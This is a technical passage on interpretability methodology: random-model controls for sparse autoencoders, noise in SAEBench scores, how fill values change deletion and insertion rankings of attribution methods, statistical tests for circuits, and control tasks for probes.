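A control can also randomise the language model and leave the SAE alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The dictionaries were 64 times as large as the activations, with 32 features active on each token. For each model, they compared five versions:

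- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that it cannot tell which token it is reading

They measured interpretability with a task called fuzzing. A language model receives a feature's description and passages with marked tokens, and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

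In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random models did worse at the smallest model size, which fits an earlier finding that interpretability scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers. The main results held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the activation dimension, and when they trained some SAEs on ten times as much text.

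The interpretability score was also insensitive to large differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with a dictionary only twice the size of the activations and four active features had a similar interpretability score to the standard SAE, even though its explained variance and loss recovered were much lower.

Loss recovered is not useful for comparing trained and random models. A random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE, so the score is a ratio of two tiny differences in loss.

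One measure did separate the trained model from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a feature most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activity, which measures how evenly the activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity on token t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ ln pₜ. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08.

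In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. For instance, one feature in layer 20 of a random Pythia-6.9B responds to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing else in common. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model responds to words in phrases about economic development.

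The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of a good feature. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against interpretability for individual features in Pythia-6.9B. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have less accurate descriptions. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, because a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe and can also score well.

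### An audit of the standard benchmark

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of SAE scores. Chanin tested six of them, including interpretability, causal editing and two versions of sparse probing. The other two measure the effect of switching features off:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male. The researcher switches off the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
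- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with separate classifiers for several professions. The researcher switches off the N features that matter most to one of them. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.

Chanin first measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the scoring procedure. From the standard deviation s of those scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to distinguish the SAEs with 95% confidence from a single run of each. With only five runs to estimate s, the required gap is 3.93 times s.

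| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | Report |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | Report |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | Report |
| Causal editing, average of both parts | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | Report |
| Causal editing, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | Avoid |
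| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | Avoid |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | Avoid |

The low noise in the causal editing average understates how much the edits vary between runs. The average's two parts have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so if they varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.013. It is actually 0.001, which means that the two parts move in opposite directions. A run that changes the intended attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more often.

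The second test tracked SCR and TPP during SAE training, since a useful score should improve as an SAE learns. Both scores fell with N = 500. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of N = 10.

Chanin then checked how well the scores distinguish SAEs. On four SAEs of clearly different designs, most scores gave broadly similar rankings. On four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants reliably, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. For several other measures, including one-feature sparse probing with five datasets, a different variant ranked first in each set of training runs.

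The third test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and measured their true quality by matching their directions to those of the known features and averaging the cosine similarities. He then calculated the rank correlation between each score and this quality. For sparse probing on features within the SAEs' capacity, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 at the standard setting. Even so, accuracy could not be used to distinguish good SAEs from better ones when the target was a single feature, because almost every SAE scored above 0.99 although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

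The correlation for SCR was 0.65 with N = 10 and −0.64 with N = 500, so changing N reverses the conclusion, and better SAEs tend to get lower scores at N = 500. Even at N = 10, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an SAE that Chanin had given the true features. The correlation for TPP rose from −0.03 at N = 10 to 0.60 at N = 500. Chanin could not check interpretability and causal editing against known features because they need real text or a real language model.

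SCR and TPP have the advantage of dropping to nearly zero when the SAE has random weights, whereas sparse probing and interpretability scores stay well above chance. But a score that separates trained SAEs from random ones can still rank the trained ones in the wrong order.

The noise also affects how to read the control experiments. Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability in a single run with 200 features. Chanin's scores with 200 features had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. If the noise was similar in Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is only about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence for either conclusion, that the trained SAE is better or that the two are the same.

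### Whether the random controls capture real structure

One defense of these scores is that the random controls score well because they contain real structure. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility for random transformers. Suppose the token vectors are already sparse sums of meaningful features, x = Dz, where D holds the features' directions and z their strengths. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix R outputs Rx = (RD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE can still look for those strengths in the output.

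Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a non-linear layer seemed to preserve this structure too. These networks also made random noise look sparser, so some of the structure may come from the network's design and not from the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The noise control supports the defence because its interpretability falls to chance once a token no longer has a consistent vector. The random models' scores therefore depend on real information about which token is present. The "Stark" feature reflects a real but uninteresting fact about the text.

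The argument is even stronger for the controls of Korznikov and colleagues, because they all take the activations of a trained Gemma or Llama model as input. If those activations contain information about sentiment, a random direction will often pick up some of it. The best frozen decoder on Gemma also used the data more directly, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. This raised its explained variance to 0.57, from 0.43 with directions drawn evenly.

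So the controls' scores are not errors, and neither paper claims that trained SAEs learn nothing. But if the defence is right that structure in the text or in Gemma's activations is enough for a high score, the score can't show that the SAE found the model's own features or that the model learned them.

The right zero point depends on the claim. If the claim is that features have accurate descriptions, guessing is a suitable zero point, and an interpretability of 0.90 is 80% of the way from 0.5 to 1. If the claim is that learning the feature directions made them interpretable, the soft-frozen control is more suitable, and 0.90 is only 23% of the way from 0.87 to 1. If the claim is about what the language model learned, the zero point should come from a random transformer.

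Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of features, in which case scores for single features would miss what they have learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually label and edit features one at a time. They also point to probing with five features, where the best control scores 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE. This only partly answers the objection, because five features is a small group and, in the Gemma results above, the gap is wider with five features than with one.

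The comparison is more informative when the input doesn't already contain the concept. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a feature that responds to one token can't detect it.

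## Deletion and insertion scores for feature attributions

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction by giving every pixel of an image, or every word of a text, a number for how much it mattered to the output. If a classifier labels a photo "goldfish", the pixels of the fish might get high numbers and the water low ones. Different methods often give different numbers for the same photo, and nobody knows the right ones, so researchers compare the methods with a score. The two most popular scores, deletion and insertion, both involve replacing part of the input with a fill value, which the analyst has to choose. The fill value, usually called a "baseline" in the literature, plays the same role for the input as the replacement value does in an ablation.

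### How the two tests work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the tests together with an attribution method, also called RISE. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
3. Replace the first batch of pixels in the ranking with the fill value, here 0, and record the probability of the same class again.
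4. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the ranking puts the decisive pixels first, the probability falls early and the area is small, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. With a good ranking, the probability should rise early, so a higher insertion score is better.

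On the image classifier ResNet50, RISE had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.108, against 0.122 to 0.142 for three other methods, and the best (highest) insertion score, 0.727, against 0.662 to 0.694. RISE runs the model on thousands of copies of the image with random regions dimmed to 0, the same fill value the deletion test uses. This may have helped its deletion score, but it can't explain the lead on insertion, where the fill is a blur.

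Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion and a plain fill for deletion. A patch restored onto a plain canvas has sharp edges, and an oval patch might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blur reduces this problem, and they add that it gives every method a higher insertion score. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can guess a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the probability would hardly fall. These are reasons to expect the output to change, but they don't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

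### Five pixels and two fill values

Suppose an image has five pixels with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's output is the sum of each pixel's brightness times a fixed weight. Replacing a pixel then lowers the output by the weight times the loss of brightness:

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Drop with black fill (0) | Drop with grey fill (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
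| B | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3 |

The output for the intact image is 10. Method 1 ranks the pixels by weight times brightness, which gives the order A, B, C, D, E. Method 2 ranks them by weight times the difference from grey, which gives E, A, C, B, D.

| Fill | Method | Output after removing 0 to 5 pixels | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
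| Black | 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 |
| Black | 2 | 10, 10, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 5.2 |
| Grey | 1 | 10, 8, 8, 7, 7, 4 | 7.4 |
| Grey | 2 | 10, 7, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 5.4 |

Method 1 scores better than method 2 when deleted pixels are painted black, but grey reverses the order. Pixel E causes much of the reversal. It is dark, and its darkness is evidence for the class, like the hole in a handwritten 0. Method 2 deletes pixel E first, and painting it black removes none of that evidence.

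Both fills are valid here. The scores measure how the image differs from an all-black or all-grey one, depending on the fill. Their sizes aren't comparable across fills, because the curve ends at 0 with black and at 4 with grey.

### Eleven fill values on real classifiers

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for the same effect in practice. They compared 11 fill values:

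- one colour for all the removed pixels: 0, the dataset's mean or median, or a random colour
- uniform or normal random noise
- material from the same image: its average colour, or its own pixels shuffled either nearby or across the whole image
- the image with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled

They applied more than 15 attribution methods to ImageNet photos, using a ResNet50, and repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with nine of the fills. On both models, the deletion ranking changed so much between fills that an analyst could pick one to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

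Picard and colleagues show these changes in plots of the rankings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) give a numerical example in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, where they scored three methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With uniform noise as the fill, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 20.2 for saliency (the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel), 23.9 for KernelSHAP and 25.2 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). With blur, the scores were 23.0, 24.9 and 19.3 in the same order, so LRP moved from last place to first.

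Combining the deletion and insertion scores doesn't remove their dependence on the fill. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and reported more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues found that this difference was still unstable across ten fills, and suspect that the earlier tests lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Changing the fill also reverses the ranking in the five-pixel example. If insertion starts from the same fill as deletion, the combined scores are 4.0 for method 1 and −0.4 for method 2 with black, but −0.8 and 3.2 with grey.

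### The argument from linear models

Picard and colleagues also prove that the best method depends on the fill even for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing pixel i with the fill value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the largest drops are replaced first.

With a fill of 0, the best order ranks pixels by wᵢxᵢ. Several well-known methods produce this order on a linear model, including RISE, gradient times input, and occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time. Saliency doesn't, because it ranks pixels by wᵢ alone.

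Their other case adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The pixel's brightness then cancels out, so only the weights matter. They conclude that saliency is optimal, but the proof has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so it adds half the pixel's weight to the output on average, and the lowest deletion score comes from disturbing the pixels with the most negative weights first, the reverse of the saliency order. Their broader conclusion still holds because the best order differs between the two fills.

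The noise fills in their experiments replace pixels. Uniform noise averages 0.5, so under the formula it favours the same order as grey in a linear model, which is method 2's order in the example. A method does best when its built-in reference matches the fill in the test. In a deep network this is only a rough guide, because later layers can respond quite differently to noise and plain grey.

### Removing information without making the image unrealistic

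A linear model has no notion of an unfamiliar image, but a trained network does. If a photo with black holes gets a low probability, the model may have lost the evidence it needed, or it may be reacting to holes that it never saw in training. Earlier studies found signs of this problem by using random rankings:

- *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites experiments by Srinivas and colleagues in which random attributions scored about as well as real methods when the top-ranked pixels went first. It therefore removed the lowest-ranked pixels first.
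- *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared six methods with random removal. Three of them tended to remove isolated pixels, as random removal does, while the others removed connected areas. Scattered holes disturb a classifier in their own right, so part of a method's score came from the pattern of its holes.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on images with the pixels already removed, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data. But the score then describes the retrained model, which may use different pixels from the original model.

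Picard and colleagues keep the model fixed and look for a better fill. They measure how much information a fill removes by how far the model's logits drop, and how unrealistic the filled image is by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced less realistic images. A mild fill such as local shuffling keeps the image more realistic but leaves much of the object recognisable.

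Even after every pixel has been replaced, the image often still contains evidence for a class. A ResNet50 given images made only of the fill confidently predicted a class for most of the fills. The curve's end point therefore partly reflects evidence that the analyst added.

The same measurements cast doubt on the stability of insertion. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly unrealistic images, because the test starts from a fully replaced image. Picard and colleagues think insertion rewards whichever method gets the model out of that state fastest, whatever fill is used. The deletion score came mostly from realistic images, but this is partly a result of the test's design, because the deletion curve is usually highest near the start, when most of the photo is intact.

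To fix this, they compute a separate fill for each model. They optimise an image until the activations entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constant terms determine the logits. To keep the image natural, they fix the strengths of its spatial frequencies at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases. The resulting images look very different for different models, and they remove more information for a given loss of realism than existing fills do.

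This is good evidence that the usual trade-off isn't fixed, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right. The optimisation lowers the activations from which the model computes its logits, so the new fill should do well on a measure based on logits. An image that is half photo and half fill can be unrealistic even if each half is realistic on its own. Picard and colleagues concede that the optimisation may not reach the best solution.

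Another approach is to replace the deleted pixels with plausible content, which *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does with an image generator. It reports a larger gap between attribution methods and random pixel selection than standard fills give. It also ranks the methods differently, especially for convolutional networks such as ResNet. When its ranking disagreed with the standard ones, people overwhelmingly preferred its top-ranked attribution. However, people can judge only whether an attribution looks sensible, and a model may have used pixels that seem irrelevant to a person.

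Picard and colleagues object that a generator can restore the evidence that the deletion test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The attribution correctly marks the snow and the test removes it, but the generator uses the context to fill the gap with new snow. The probability of "husky" stays high, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. They also show two very different selections of pixels, one of them random, that lead to nearly the same reconstruction and would get similar deletion scores.

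### The three parts of a faithfulness criterion

Deletion and insertion are two of many criteria for judging attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes each criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to aggregate the assessments. Here are six of the criteria it covers:

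| Criterion | Comparisons | A good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Top-ranked pixels set to 0, in growing numbers | A low class score | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred copy, in growing numbers | A high class score | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected words deleted | A large drop in the class score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected words kept | Little or no drop | None needed |
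| Infidelity | Random disturbances of the input | A change close to the one the attributions predict | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | A drop that tracks the set's total attribution | Correlation |

The paper proves that such criteria can disagree even when the fill stays the same. Its example is a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so an explanation that gives exactly these numbers has perfect infidelity. But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves 7. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 19, more than removing any other pair. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore each rank a different one of three explanations best.

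A better fill value wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the criteria measure different things. Infidelity tests whether the attribution scores predict the effects of small changes, sufficiency tests whether the chosen features are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. The paper argues that most disagreement among criteria arises because they measure different things, not because they use different procedures to measure the same thing. It acknowledges that disagreement over the fill value can be of either kind.

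The distinction between settings that change the question and settings that are arbitrary fits deletion and insertion scores fairly well. Removing pixels and restoring them answer different questions, as noising and denoising do inside a model. Choosing between signed attributions and absolute values also changes the question, because the first ranks pixels by their support for the class and the second by their influence in either direction. The number of pixels per step and the exact strength of a blur are arbitrary. Different draws of random noise only add sampling error.

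The fill value depends on how specific the claim is. The paper's main case is a US rule that lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by replacing parts of an application with those of an approved reference applicant, which serve as the fill values. The lender has to explain why the application fell short, and official guidance gives the example of comparing it with applicants at or just above the passing score. The paper therefore argues for a reference close to the approval threshold. The researchers' illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure, which could produce different reasons.

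The claim "these pixels made the model predict goldfish" doesn't specify what the photo is being compared with. The analyst can make it more specific, for example by asking what distinguishes the photo from a plain grey one. Otherwise, the choice between replacing pixels with the mean colour and blurring them is arbitrary, and a ranking that depends on this choice doesn't show which attribution method is better.

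### How far the settings can move a ranking

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how much freedom these choices give an analyst. They allowed three step sizes, three fills, and attributions with or without normalisation, all common in published work. They then searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under at least one combination. Two of those wins were by about 0.4 points on scores near 20, with no error bars, so they may effectively be ties. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5.

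Individual scores changed even more. The best combination lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.2 to 7.9. Part of this drop probably comes from a change of unit. The areas appear to be sums over the removal steps, so removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 would roughly halve the score of the same explanation.

One proposal is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41 (lower is better), with standard deviations of up to 0.31, so the top two are indistinguishable. An average rank is harder to manipulate than a single result, but the analyst still chooses which combinations to include. If some combinations measure different things, the average mixes them and has no clear interpretation.

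The *User guidelines* for Quantus, an open-source library of explanation metrics, list three parameters that usually influence results significantly: the fill, the normalisation, and whether the attributions are signed. They recommend including a random explanation as a control to check that the metric behaves well. They also warn that the library's version of a metric may differ from the original, partly because some papers leave out their hyperparameter choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, also compares the deletion and insertion curves with a random ordering and notes that both depend on the fill.

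*MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a type of vision model, follows this advice in part. It specified mean colour as its main fill and fixed the method's settings before scoring 1,000 held-out images, then repeated the test on the same attributions with a blur as the fill. Choosing the fill in advance prevents the researchers from later picking the one that gives the best result, and the repeat checks whether the result depends on the fill.

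## Ways to test whether a score's size means anything

Researchers check deletion scores with random orderings and second fills, and similar checks exist for other interpretability scores. Researchers also use bootstrap intervals to measure sampling noise, and models with a known mechanism to see whether a high score goes with a correct explanation. Each check catches a different error, so a score can pass one and still mislead.

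### Random circuits and random directions

A null distribution is the range of scores that a procedure produces when there is nothing to find. An analyst can build one for a circuit in three steps:

1. Draw B random circuits, usually with as many edges as the real one.
2. Score each of them under exactly the same settings as the real circuit.
3. Count the random circuits that score at least as high. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1).

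*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, recommends this formula because adding 1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of draws, B. The number of draws only limits the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100.

Like a percentile, a small p-value doesn't mean that the score is high, or that no other circuit could match it. Random circuits are easy to outscore if their edges are drawn one at a time, because those edges mostly lead nowhere and the circuits carry little information. Drawing complete paths from input to output makes the test harder.

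For patching experiments, the equivalent control is a random direction or subspace of the activations. Chlon and colleagues patched a low-dimensional subspace that they had fitted to carry the relevant information in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with random subspaces, matched for the number of dimensions and the size of the change. These are the shares of the logit difference restored at layer 24, with 95% bootstrap intervals:

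| Task | Whole activation | Fitted subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key binding | 0.510 | 0.254 (0.237 to 0.270) | 0.008 (0.006 to 0.011) |
| Next symbol in a random sequence | 0.887 | 0.880 (0.814 to 0.946) | −0.047 (−0.090 to −0.005) |

The fitted subspace clearly beats the random one on both tasks. But it restores nearly as much as the whole activation on the next-symbol task, and only half as much as the whole activation on key binding. This difference isn't visible from the random control alone, because the control scores close to zero on both tasks.

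A random subspace is also a weak baseline, because it is not fitted to anything. Fitting a subspace to shuffled targets with the same procedure would show how much of the effect fitting alone can produce.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria for a good circuit into five statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the analyst keeps unless the data make it implausible:

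- Equivalence: the circuit beats the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between 50% and the observed share.
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores on single prompts are unrelated to the full model's. The statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relations. Shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts shows how large it gets by chance.
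- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing a superfluous edge does, in over 90% of comparisons. To get superfluous edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. The statistic is the share of comparisons in which the circuit's own edge matters more.
- Sufficiency: the circuit is more faithful than less than 90% of random circuits. The statistic is the share of 100 random circuits that it beats.
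- Partial necessity: ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time. The statistic is again a share of 100 comparisons.

For a good circuit, the equivalence, independence and minimality tests should not reject the null hypothesis, and the other two tests should. At the 5% significance level that Shi and colleagues used, rejection requires at least 96 wins out of 100. A threshold of 95 would be too low, because a circuit with a true win rate of 90% would reach it about 6% of the time.

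The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Test | Compiled | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
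| Sufficiency: size of the random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | not reported | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the rest of the model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results count the circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from superfluous ones.

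The IOI circuit fails every strict test but still beats random circuits that contain 90% of the model. Both can be true because the strict tests check for any departure from an ideal circuit, however small. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are far from arbitrary, but they are larger than they need to be. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit can be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

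The equivalence test does not measure how large the differences are. A circuit that falls 0.01 logits short on every prompt would fail, while one that is 2 logits too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%.

A pass on a strict test can also come from a lack of data. Greater-Than fails with a measured dependence (HSIC) that rounds to 0.000, while induction passes with a value that rounds to 0.001 and a p-value of 0.669. HSIC values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

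The result of the partial necessity test depends on what replaces the ablated activations. When Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

### Untrained models

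*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomising a neural network's weights, rerunning the entire analysis, and repeating this enough times to build a null distribution of scores. Neuroscientists did the same kind of check in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

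The paper tries this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. For each task, it compares a trained model with 100 randomised versions:

- Sentiment of film reviews, in Google's early language model BERT: every trained layer beats guessing by a large margin, but none is distinguishable from the random models.
- Parts of speech, also in BERT: only the middle layers beat the random models.
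- Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160M: the token vectors alone explain about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top of them lower this to 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers do better than that.

The comparison shows how much training adds. BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment, because random layers pass on much of what is in the input, as Heap and colleagues' random transformers did.

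Which weights to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In the geography test, the random models kept their trained token vectors, so the difference in score between the trained and random models shows only what the trained layers contribute. Randomising the token vectors too would show what the whole model had learned.

This control suits probes better than circuits. A random model is barely more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one, so normalising a faithfulness score would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

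### Control tasks for probes

Another option is to keep the model and replace the task with a meaningless one, called a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's label.

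They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead reports the proportion of the control task's error that disappears on the real task, which is the normalised score with the control as its zero point. The last column below applies that formula to Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Error reduction |
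|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 90% |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 63% |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 | 86% |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting grammatical links between words, one MLP was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

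A control can also reverse a ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps with both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

That explanation exposes a weakness of the method, because control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe if word identity is easier to read from one layer than another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control. Selectivity would rank it the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

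Each word also has to keep the same random label wherever it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits this requirement, describing control tasks only as random labels assigned to inputs. If a word's label could change each time, no probe could beat guessing on new text, and the control wouldn't measure memorisation.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written-out reasoning, will lead to success when patched. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore uses two controls.

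One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recover position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any link between a label and its individual state. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their accuracy.

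### Explanations as statistical estimates

The argument of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes beyond adding controls. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which a researcher estimates from limited data. The researcher makes three choices: which questions the explanation should answer, what form it can take, and how to measure its errors. The loss of an explanation e is then

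L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. In a faithfulness test, e is a circuit and the question is what the model outputs on the task's prompts. Any circuit a researcher reports is an estimate of the one with the lowest loss, so it needs a comparison with other hypotheses as well as a measure of spread.

The paper distinguishes four ways this can go wrong. The estimate can be noisy. Even the best explanation of the chosen form can fit badly. The measured quantity may not match the claim, for example when a researcher uses a probe to show that a concept is readable and concludes that the network computes it. Several incompatible explanations can also fit equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

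A small example from the paper shows why more data doesn't help with non-identifiability. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. We test each possible circuit by setting the other nodes to 0:

| | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | Output for X = 0 after setting A to 1 | Output for X = 0 after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
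| Circuit with A only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits score 100% on ordinary inputs. A bootstrap interval around each score would have zero width, because no input separates them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one either, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the interventions in the last two columns distinguish the circuit with both nodes from the other two.

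*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced its output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

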